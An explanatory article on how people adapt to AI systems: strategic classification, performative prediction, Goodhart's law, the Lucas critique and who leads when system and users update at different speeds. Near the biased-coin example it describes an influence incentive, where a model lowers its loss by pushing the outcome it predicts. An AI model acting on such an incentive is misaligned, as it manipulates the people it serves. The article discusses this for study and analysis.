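# How people adapt to AI systems, and what this means for optimisation and oversight

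## What does it mean to treat people as a fixed environment?

Most AI systems work among people, who adapt to them. People learn what a system rewards, find ways around its rules, and stop checking work that is usually right. Yet engineers tend to train and test these systems as though people's behaviour would stay the same. This treats people as a *fixed environment*, which means assuming that what they do does not depend on the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation.

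An email spam filter is a simple case. Engineers collect past messages, label each one as spam or legitimate, and fit a model that separates the two. The theory behind such filters assumes that the training messages are a random sample of the mail to come. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) points out that this is impossible, because the mail to come does not exist yet. To measure the effect of the false assumption, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on older and older mail from two private mailboxes and tested it on the most recent month. They measured error as the share of pairs, one spam and one legitimate message, that the filter ranked the wrong way round. Their results show that the assumption can be false and still do little harm for months. In one mailbox, the error rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between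 0.1% and 0.2% with mail six or seven months old. In the other, it went from about 0.015% to 0.025%, a change well inside the margin of error.

Mail changes for more than one reason, though. Spam to the second mailbox dropped abruptly when McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline, and that would have happened whatever filter was running. A spammer who rewords a message to get past the filter is responding to the filter. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) names two assumptions that separate these cases. *Stationarity* means that the data after deployment look like the training data. *Exogeneity* means that the process producing the data is independent of the policy, which here is the filter. The McColo shutdown violated only stationarity, while rewording violates both. The mailbox experiment cannot show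 how much of the lost accuracy came from each kind of change. One hint that rewording contributed is that message bodies seemed to go out of date faster than headers, perhaps because spammers rewrite their text to fool filters but keep sending it through the same networks.

### Where people sit in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard notation for all this, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of

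- states *s*, the situations the system can meet;
- actions *a*, the things it can do;
- transitions P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores the result.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the system searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

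This list has no separate entry for people. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. By that rule, a robot's environment includes its own motors and its users.

Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, write out how a second decision-maker disappears into P. They tested their method on a simulated game of pursuit, but the algebra carries over to people. In simplified form, with *b* for what the person does:

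P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s, a) × W(s′ | s, a, b)

Here *h* is the person's behaviour, given as the probability of each response *b* to what the system has just done, and W is what the rest of the world does next. In a hypothetical example, an AI drafts a report with an error in it. The reviewer opens the source documents 80% of the time and, when they do, catches the error 90% of the time. Under P, the chance of a catch is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Six months later, the reviewer trusts the drafts more and opens the documents only 30% of the time, so the chance of catching such an error falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. P has changed because *h* has, even though the task and the software are the same.

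Rewards that come from clicks, ratings or purchases all depend on people, but the reward alone doesn't show this. For example, a company that trains a chatbot against a *reward model*, a fixed statistical summary of past human ratings, treats the raters' tastes as if they hadn't changed since it collected the ratings.

Treating people as a fixed environment still allows them to react to every action, since *h* depends on *a*. But it assumes that their reaction to the same action in the same situation does not depend on the policy behind it. This assumption would not hold for a customer who accepts a 20% discount at once from a shop that seldom cuts prices, but holds out for more if the shop's algorithm cuts prices whenever customers hesitate.

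Developers increasingly train chat assistants in conversation with other language models that play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that these simulators are too predictable and too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users offered more information up front and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the assistant more kindly than people did. These differences make *h* wrong from the start. A second error develops over time, because people learn about the assistant across conversations, while a simulated user reacts within a conversation but starts each new one with the same *h* unless someone rebuilds it.

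### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

The strictest assumption is that people's behaviour, *h*, is the same under every policy. If so, engineers can test a new policy on old records, since only the system's side of the interaction differs.

A weaker assumption is that behaviour can change but the *response rule*, the mapping from a policy to what people then do, stays fixed. Each policy π then has its own transitions and rewards, P_π and R_π, because people behave differently under different policies. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced this version on the grounds that existing frameworks ignored the effect of a deployed policy on its environment. If the rule is stable, designers can in principle learn it by deploying several policies and observing what people do under each. They can then take people's responses into account when choosing a policy. The difficulty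 is that each observation requires deploying a policy on real people. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods therefore hold the environment fixed during each round of retraining, and so end up with a policy that falls short of the best one.

The response rule itself can also change, because people discover a trick, share what they have learned, or get a new tool. Spammers who acquire a language model, for example, can write mail unlike anything in the record of how spammers used to respond. Researchers who train several AI agents together call this the *moving target problem*. Because every agent is learning, the best action for any one of them in the same state changes over time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's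 policies.

Whether people respond by a fixed rule or a changing one depends partly on what the model includes in its state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that adjusts gradually to a policy, so that its present condition depends on its own past as well as the policy. An observer who looked only at the policy would see people respond one way in January and another way in June, and conclude that the rule had changed. If the state also records how far the adjustment has gone, the rule is stable again. This works for gradual adjustment, but not for a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

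The assumptions an optimiser needs about people depend on the task. To forecast next week's error rate under an existing policy, it needs people's behaviour to stay the same for only another week. To choose a better policy from old records, it also needs behaviour to stay nearly the same under the candidate policies, which is more plausible for small changes than for large ones. To find the policy that will be best after people have adjusted, the designers must have learned the rule that describes how people respond to policies, and that rule must be stable. If the rule keeps changing, there is no lasting optimum. The designers can only track the changes, which helps only if they measure faster than the rule changes.

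### Best response, proxies and Goodhart's law

The simplest response rule, taken from game theory, is to choose a *best response*, the action that serves someone best given what the other side does. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side, the *leader*, commits first, and the other, the *follower*, sees the commitment and chooses a best response. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of a bank that lends on the basis of credit scores. The bank leads by announcing its rule, and applicants follow, perhaps by signing up for many credit cards to raise their scores with little effort. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the bank optimises in place of repayment, which is what it wants.

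Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) work through an example in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. A statistician fits a prediction rule on historical data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the rule. People who come later can inflate their inputs at a known cost. Suppose the rule adds β points for each unit of some input, and inflating that input by *a* units costs a person (c/2)a². The person's net gain is βa − (c/2)a², which is largest at a = β/c, so every prediction is too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone inflates the input by half a unit and gets one point too many.

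A statistician who expects this can correct the predictions by subtracting that one point from everybody. People still inflate, because anyone who stopped would end up a point too low. Inflating gains them nothing and leaves each of them worse off by β²/(2c), here half a point.

The repair depends on the second assumption. The statistician has to know the response rule, including people's costs, and in this model everyone faces the same costs. Hennessy and Goodhart mention work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

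Charles Goodhart, the second author, is the economist behind *Goodhart's law*. As he first put it, a regularity that statisticians find in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Steele (1999) argues in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be real, rather than a fluke in the data, and still depend on the institutions in force when somebody collected the data. For example, credit scores predicted repayment while few people had a reason to manage their scores.

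*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which over-optimising a metric fails, some of which don't depend on people's reactions. For instance, choosing the top scorer on a noisy test partly selects for luck. On its own, a falling return on a proxy is therefore weak evidence that people have adapted.

### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem in government policy long before. Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised the standard way of using statistical models of the economy. Modellers wrote next period's economy as a function F(y, x, θ, ε) of its present state *y*, government policy *x*, numbers θ that summarised how consumers and firms behave, and random shocks ε. They estimated θ from past data, then held it fixed while they simulated policies that no government had tried. Lucas objected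 that θ reflects decisions people make based on the policy they expect, so a different policy rule, with parameters λ, produces a different θ. The modeller therefore needs the function θ(λ), which is equivalent to the response rule.

In Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment, the credit's effect depends on how long firms expect it to last. Firms that expect it to end move purchases forward to qualify, while firms that believe it is permanent have no reason to hurry. Lucas calculated that introducing the same credit raises investment about seven times as much where credits are frequent and always brief as where they are rare and, once granted, permanent. With a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. The government's action is identical in each comparison, and only the policy behind it differs. These results come from a stylised model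 in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic lag to lower the 4.5 figure somewhat.

Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well, which they did partly because forecasters kept re-estimating them. But success at forecasting a few quarters ahead was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a policy change. An AI system's accuracy on held-out test data has the same limit, because it measures how well the system fits behaviour under the old policy.

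Lucas granted that people usually adapt slowly, but this did not reassure him much. He argued that an openly temporary tax surcharge changes spending habits at once, and that slow changes do harm that short-term evaluations leave out. When a government changes policy without any announced pattern, people's responses may shift in ways no statistician can predict. Lucas concluded that if policy makers want to forecast how citizens will respond, they "must take the latter into their confidence". This advice suits tax policy better than spam filtering, because spammers could use a filter's rules to evade it.

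### The clocks of AI systems and of people

Lucas's remarks about slow and sudden adaptation raise the question of which timescale to use. AI systems and people each change on several timescales, although AI systems are often described as faster. Trivedi and colleagues observe that changes which might take an organisation months can take days with AI, while human skills, routines and laws shift over weeks, months or years. The Markov decision process does not specify which timescale matters, since its time steps need not match any fixed interval of real time. The intervals below are rough orders of magnitude.

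| Clock | What changes at each tick | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI: a reply | One action; the policy stays as it was | Seconds |
| AI: a retraining run | The policy | Hours to months |
| AI: a new model | The policy, and often the range of possible actions | Months |
| People: an action | One choice; the habit behind it stays as it was | Seconds to days |
| People: a habit | What someone usually does in a given situation | Days to months |
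| People: a skill | What someone is able to do | Months to years |
| People: a rule | What an organisation or a law allows or requires | Months to years |

Whether the system or the people adapting to it are "faster" depends on their *update frequencies*, meaning how often the system's policy changes compared with how often people revise their behaviour. Zrnic and colleagues show that the ratio of these frequencies can decide which side ends up as leader, and they too use the example of a spam filter. If engineers retrain the filter every couple of hours and spammers rework their messages once a week, the filter is faster, but if the same filter stays in place for many months, the spammers are faster.

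A chatbot with frozen weights is in that second position. It answers in seconds, but its policy may stay the same for half a year, while its users need perhaps a few afternoons to learn which phrasing gets them what they want. Its results can drift as they do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the same effect among AI agents that learn side by side, where an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because the others have updated theirs. However, an operator can change the chatbot's policy in an afternoon while its weights stay frozen, by rewriting its standing instructions or giving it a memory of earlier conversations.

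## Who moves first when the AI updates faster than people?

The side that adapts more slowly can, in effect, commit first. When spammers change their tactics more slowly than the filter updates, the filter ends up responding to them. Early research on such contests assumed that the system always committed first.

### When the system commits first

*Strategic classification* is the study of rules for classifying people who can change the information the rules use. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads, because they can do so cheaply.

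In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts or rejects each applicant. A second player, Contestant, represents all the applicants. Contestant sees the classifier and can then change the applicants' features, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a change is worthwhile if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants who get the decision their original features warrant.

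Jury's best response to gaming is often to set a higher threshold. Suppose admission is worth the price of 100 books to every family, but not of 101, and the school wants the families that already own at least 100. It should demand 200. A family with 100 books will buy the 100 it lacks, but a family with 99 would need 101 more and won't buy them, so the school gets exactly the families it wanted. However, families with 100 to 199 books now have to buy more to get a place they deserved anyway.

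Hardt and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a raised bar can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when costs are *separable*. The books are an example, since the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between the costs of the two states. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and simulated the spammers' responses. The method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

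*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) extends the game to many rounds. It measures the system by its *Stackelberg regret*, the gap between its average loss and the loss it would have had if it had used the best single classifier throughout and people had responded to that classifier instead. The system still moves first in every round, and people still respond immediately.

### How speed decides who leads

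Zrnic and colleagues drop the assumption of an instant response. They call a system *proactive* if it updates more slowly than people and *reactive* if it updates faster. An *epoch* begins when the slower side makes a change, and the faster side then makes τ updates before the slower side changes again. If τ is large, the faster side has time to settle on its best response. The slower side therefore has a leader's problem, because its outcome depends on the best response to its choice. Ride-hailing drivers act as leaders when they log off together to push up fares.

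Two theorems make the idea precise. Both assume that people are *no-regret learners*, who over time do about as well on average as the best single action in hindsight. The theorems define "best" in importantly different ways.

**If the system is slower**, people's average result within an epoch must approach the best they could get against the current model. This gives them time to catch up, which rules out a system that gains from people while they are still learning. The system's loss, once people have responded, must be a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its model, so that a search cannot get stuck in a minor dip. The loss must also be bounded and free of sudden jumps. The system needs no information about people's costs. It shifts its model slightly in a random direction, waits an epoch, measures the loss and adjusts the model.

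Under these assumptions, as τ grows without limit, the system's total loss over T epochs exceeds that of the best model it could have led with by at most a constant times √d × T^(3/4), where *d* is the number of model parameters. The bound on the average excess per epoch therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs. Zrnic and colleagues also show that a fixed, finite τ is enough if people improve step by step from where they left off and the problem has enough curvature.

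**If the system is faster**, the theorem requires people's average result to approach that of the best single action, given how the system reacts to each action. The system must reach its own best response within each epoch. People's updates must depend continuously on what has happened so far, their possible actions must be bounded, and each side's loss as leader must be continuous. Then, as τ and the number of epochs grow, people do on average as well as an ideal leader would, and the system does as well as an ideal follower facing that leader. The theorem doesn't require people's problem to be convex, but it assumes that they find the best action anyway, which may be a stronger requirement.

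Both results are about a very wide gap in speed, and a narrower gap can produce a different outcome. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) studies a procedure in which two players learn from their own costs. When the follower adapts much faster than the leader, play approaches a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where the leader makes its best choice given how the follower will reply. With other settings, the same procedure approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player leads and each one's action is the best reply to the other's.

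### A regression worked through

Zrnic and colleagues compare the two orders of play in a linear regression. In the version with one feature, each person has an original feature x₀, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a true outcome y = x₀ + noise, so the true weight is 1. Everyone can shift their feature by the same amount μ, up to a budget of B = 2, without changing the true outcome. The system sees x₀ + μ and predicts θ(x₀ + μ), where θ is the system's chosen weight.

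People want high predictions, so their gain is θμ. The system's loss is half the mean squared error, which works out as

loss = noise term + ½(1 − θ)² + ½θ²μ²

The middle term is the system's loss from giving too little weight to an informative feature, and the last term is its loss from rewarding the shift. The same results hold for several features if the true weights form a vector of length 1.

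If a system treats people as fixed, it fits the old data, in which nobody has shifted, and chooses θ = 1. People then use their whole budget.

A system that moves first and anticipates people's response accounts for the shift of 2 that any positive weight will cause. It minimises ½(1 − θ)² + 2θ², and setting the slope to zero gives 5θ = 1, so θ = 0.2. The feature is still informative, but the system has to discount it heavily.

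If the system moves second, people choose μ and the system then finds the best weight for it, θ = 1/(1 + μ²). People who anticipate this choose μ to maximise μ/(1 + μ²). The maximum is at μ = 1, half their budget, where θ = 0.5.

| | θ | μ | System's loss beyond noise | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System treats people as fixed | 1 | 2 | 0 + ½ × 1² × 2² = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| System leads and anticipates people | 0.2 | 2 | ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² × 2² = 0.4 | 0.4 |
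| System follows, people anticipate it | 0.5 | 1 | ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| System follows, people ignore its reaction | 0.2 | 2 | ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² × 2² = 0.4 | 0.4 |

People who expect the system to react quickly hold back, because the more they shift the feature, the less weight the system gives it. Up to μ = 1, the larger shift more than makes up for the smaller weight. Beyond that point, the weight falls faster than the shift grows, so people who go all the way to 2 end up with 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they would get by stopping at 1. People with a budget of 1 or less can't go past that point, so it makes no difference who moves first.

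The system also gains from following, because in this example the shift that people like best is the one that hurts the system most. If it leads, it has to pick a weight that can withstand the full shift, but if it follows, it only has to fit the shift people actually made. Zrnic and colleagues note that with other losses, either side may prefer to lead or to follow.

The last row of the table shows that speed alone does not help here. If people look only at the current weight, they shift by 2, retraining settles on 0.2, and the fast system does no better than one that moves first. The improvement from 0.4 to 0.25 comes entirely from people shifting less.

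That restraint is harder to achieve than the formula implies, because μ is a single choice made for everybody. One applicant among thousands barely affects the next retraining, so they gain by shifting the full 2 whatever the others do. If everyone does this, the outcome is the last row again. Holding back makes sense for a large spam operation or a group that can coordinate, but not for someone applying for a loan alone.

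The example also leaves out an easy remedy, a constant term in the regression. With one, the system could subtract the common shift from every prediction, much like the correction that Hennessy and Goodhart describe, and only the noise would remain, whichever side moved first. The exact figures therefore matter less than the mechanism. But a constant cannot fully undo manipulation when only some people manipulate, as in the paper's other example.

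### The simulated classifier

That example uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a person belongs in the positive class. Only people in the negative class manipulate their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is ever worse off in this setting when people lead, and use simulations to see when the order makes a difference.

In the first set, people had one feature and a fixed budget for shifting it. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, and the faster side updated 200 times per epoch. With a budget of 2, both sides clearly did better when people led if 10% or 50% of the population truly belonged in the positive class. When 90% did, or when the budget was only 1, the two sides reached the same equilibrium whichever led. Even then, both generally did better with people leading if the run ended after a finite number of epochs.

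The second set replaced the budget with a penalty that rose with the square of the shift. With a small penalty, both sides again did better when people led. With a penalty 20 times as large, the advantage shrank, and it disappeared when 90% of the population belonged in the positive class.

These simulations used optimisation algorithms in place of people. As leaders, the algorithms learned slowly, by trying small random changes and tracking the results. Spammers who adapt once a week would need more than 950 years to get through 50,000 epochs. The simulations confirm that the mathematics works, but they are not evidence that real people would find the equilibrium soon enough for it to matter.

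### Fast institutions that end up worse off

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) reaches a less comfortable conclusion about speed. It models a population of lenders, each either moderate or strict. Good applicants, who would repay a loan, can leave their applications unchanged or pay to improve them. Bad applicants can fake their information cheaply or pay more to become creditworthy. Moderate lenders cannot detect faking. Strict lenders refuse fakers, but they also refuse good applicants who have not improved their applications.

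Nobody in this model looks ahead. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, as if people and lenders copied whoever was doing well. A parameter *r* sets how fast lenders change relative to applicants. In the baseline model the populations can settle in one of two states:

- All lenders are strict, good applicants pay to improve, and bad applicants fake and get nothing.
- All lenders are moderate, good applicants pay nothing, and bad applicants fake and get loans.

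When Couto and colleagues ran the model from a grid of starting points, lenders that changed faster than applicants more often ended up in the moderate state, which was worse for them than the strict one. The share of starting points that led to the moderate state was 30% when both groups changed at the same speed and 52% when lenders changed five times as fast. In these runs, 85% of applicants were good, and lenders earned 20 on a repaid loan and lost 50 on a failed one. The average applicant therefore earned a lender 0.85 × 20 = 17 in the strict state and 17 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 in the moderate state.

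The model's equations suggest why. Once all bad applicants fake, being moderate still pays better than being strict as long as more than about 44% of good applicants have not improved their applications, because strict lenders turn those applicants away. Good applicants stop improving when fewer than 10% of lenders are strict. If lenders adapt quickly, nearly all of them can become moderate before good applicants improve, and then no one has a reason to change. A lender that turned strict on its own would lose all its good customers. If lenders adapt more slowly, good applicants have time to improve, and being strict then pays better.

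Couto and colleagues say that their finding does not entirely fit with that of Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that the difference may come from having many decision-makers instead of one. That is probably part of it. A single lender with the whole market could stay strict until good applicants had adapted and then collect its 17, whereas competing lenders cannot wait. Other assumptions differ as well:

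- In the regression, people who foresee the system's reaction manipulate less. In the lending model nobody foresees anything, and in the baseline version faking always beats honest improvement.
- The regression can lower a weight by any amount, while lenders have two settings, neither of which is accurate for everyone.
- Zrnic and colleagues compare the losses at two equilibria with a very wide gap in speed. Couto and colleagues count how many starting points lead to each state, with lenders at most a few times faster. Speed in their model does not move the resting states or make them stable.

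In both models, fast systems adjust to whatever slow people are doing, and the people benefit. The system also benefits in the regression model, but not in the lending model, where lenders would be better off if they could commit in advance. When both sides want to lead, each has a reason to adapt more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues remark that this contest might prevent any interaction at all.

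Speed also matters less than what the system can detect. When Couto and colleagues let moderate lenders recognise fakes, 96% of starting points led to a state in which lenders were moderate, good applicants faced no extra burden and bad applicants improved honestly. This result assumes perfect detection, which Couto and colleagues call a strong assumption.

### Why quick retraining does not make people a fixed environment

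The fast system in the regression refits its weight to the latest data, as if people would stay as they are, and gets a lower loss than the system that anticipates their response. But the result of Zrnic and colleagues does not mean that designers can stop thinking about people.

The assumption is true within an epoch, because people don't move until the next one, but false across epochs. People shift by 1 instead of 2 only because they expect the system to react, so their behaviour does depend on the policy if "policy" includes the rule for retraining as well as the current weight.

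An operator who overlooks this can raise the loss by stopping retraining. Suppose the fast system has settled at θ = 0.5 and μ = 1, and the operator, seeing stable data and a steady loss of 0.25, stops retraining to save money. People now have reason to expect that a bigger shift won't lower the weight, so they use their full budget, though nothing else about them has changed. The loss rises to ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5² × 2² = 0.625, and people's gain doubles from 0.5 to 1.

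### When people cannot predict the system

The theorem for fast systems relies on a demanding assumption, that the people who lead can learn how the system will react. They don't need to know the algorithm, since they can try things and see what happens after the system has reacted. But the same action has to bring roughly the same reaction each time. If engineers keep changing the objective or the data the system uses, what people learned last month may be wrong this month. The system can still fit whatever people do, but the theorem no longer predicts what they will do.

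People who can't work out how a system makes decisions may still adapt to it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that uses a gaming-resistant classifier of the kind Hardt and colleagues proposed, but keeps it secret. Borrowers guess the rule from other people's results and adjust to their guess. The *price of opacity* is the lender's error rate when borrowers guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

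Small mistakes in the guess can have large effects because people who game a rule tend to stop just past where they think the cut-off is. If the real cut-off is 100 and borrowers believe it is 99, everyone who could have reached 100 stops at 99, and the lender refuses them all. In a simulation with one feature, the price of opacity stayed at around 30 percentage points even when people had located the cut-off almost exactly.

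Ghalme and colleagues also simulated how borrowers would respond, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each borrower had seen only a few other cases, and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. When borrowers had few cases to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the good-risk borrowers it would have approved under a public rule. Some of them would have qualified if they had changed nothing. Secrecy can also lower the error rate, since people's mistakes sometimes cancel out the lender's, but a lender can hardly plan on that.

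Rapid updating may work like secrecy even if the operator publishes every version, because by the time people have studied one, another is in use. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. Each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a high γ means a long memory. The system's worst-case number of mistakes can be 1/(1 − γ) times as high as when people see the current classifier, which is 10 times as high if γ is 0.9. In other cases the increase depends on how many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. These bounds apply to systems that don't randomise, and typical results may be much better.

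Real people also misread rules they can see. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much each feature counts and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies support the idea that people have these biases. In its analysis, the biases can leave the firm better or worse off than it would be with fully rational people. The firm could be better off in the regression, for example, if people use their whole budget on a feature with no true weight, since they then gain nothing and the system loses nothing.

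Others may not try to understand the rule at all. *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification* (Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models people who copy the most extreme behaviour among their contacts, so a trick can spread among people who don't know why it works. In the model, people change their features more when they have more contacts, and gaming increases more than honest improvement.

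One answer is to train the system against a more realistic response rule. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) does so with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. The designers still need to know which biases people have and how strong they are. Ghalme and colleagues show that if a lender knew how borrowers would guess its secret rule, it could learn a robust classifier much as before. But by hiding the rule, the lender makes it harder for itself to know how borrowers will guess.

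## Does retraining on people's responses settle down?

An operator who cannot foresee how people will respond to a system can still retrain it on their actual responses. People then respond to the new version, and the operator retrains again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which this cycle ends in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

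In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number. Suppose a video platform predicts that people will watch a video for θ minutes, and promotes the video more if the prediction is higher. People then watch for 1 + εθ minutes on average, where 1 is the number of minutes they would watch without the promotion and ε is the number of extra minutes they watch for each minute predicted. At each retraining, the platform sets θ to the average it has just observed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses a similar example.

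With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, retraining gives predictions of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A prediction of 2 would stay fixed, because people would then watch for 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 minutes. With ε = 1.5, the predictions grow without limit: 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on. Real viewing time has a ceiling, so the response can't stay linear forever, but retraining doesn't stop the growth.

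### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data, both features and outcomes, that people produce when model θ is in use. This is a response rule in the sense used earlier, and it has to be stable: deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. Retraining picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced. Whether this converges depends on three quantities:

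- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly people respond. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. A loss with γ above zero is bowl-shaped everywhere, with no flat stretches.

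Retraining converges to a single point if ε < γ/β. Suppose the model changes by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If that is less than 1, each change is smaller than the one before. The video platform minimises squared error, for which β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

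Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of these assumptions does not hold. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, the model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond. But retraining often converges even when the condition fails. In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, only the weakest of four response strengths, 0.01, met the condition. A version with two features still converged at a strength of 25, and began to oscillate at some strength above that and no higher than 100.

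### Stable points and optimal points

A model is at a *stable point* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining then returns the same model. The *optimum* is the model with the lowest *performative risk*, which is its expected loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A stable model does at least as well as any alternative on the data that results from deploying the stable model. The optimal model does at least as well as any alternative when each is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce.

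In the video example the two coincide, provided that the spread of viewing times around the average does not depend on θ. They differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues about a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the results are:

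| | θ | Predicted chance of heads if X = 1 | True chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimum | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the coin's bias by almost 7 percentage points, but its predictions push the coin further from 50:50. This makes the coin easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. If the coin were a person, this would be an influence incentive, since the system lowers its loss by changing the thing it is predicting.

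Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when people respond weakly and the loss curves strongly.

### Strong and abrupt responses

People's behaviour can also jump, especially when an institution acts on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin, where public school pupils predicted to have a low chance of graduating get extra help.

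A hypothetical hospital predicts what share of a group of patients will need readmission. If the prediction is above 20%, nurses phone the patients after discharge, and 10% come back. Otherwise nobody phones, and 30% come back. A prediction of 30% therefore leads to a rate of 10%. When the hospital retrains and predicts 10%, the calls stop and the rate returns to 30%, so there is no stable point for retraining to reach.

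Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They prove that if a no-regret learner produces a series of models, an even mixture of them becomes stable, however people respond. "Stable" here means no single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture produces.

The hospital can achieve this by fitting its prediction to all past months instead of just the last one. Starting from 30%, its next predictions are 10%, 20%, 23%, 20% and 22%, and they gradually settle at 20%. But the readmission rate keeps alternating between 10% and 30%, so the prediction is right on average but about 10 points off every month.

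For strong but steady responses, Hardt proposes adding a penalty δθ² for large predictions. In the video example, each retraining then gives (1 + εθ)/(1 + δ). With ε = 1.5 and δ = 1, the predictions run 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and tend to 2 instead of growing without limit. But people who see a prediction of 2 watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, so the settled prediction is half the true figure. Hardt argues that the penalised predictions still rank the videos by their appeal without promotion, provided that promotion affects every video equally strongly.

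Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of each round's training text is new human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by 10% per round and halves in seven rounds. If developers also keep all the old text in the training pool, halving the gap in later rounds takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. The calculation assumes that the models do not change how people write.

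### When people respond gradually

In the setting described so far, people respond immediately and their past behaviour has no effect. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let people's behaviour depend on both the current model and their previous behaviour, and call this version *stateful*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a Markov decision process in which the state is the current data distribution and the action is the model to deploy.

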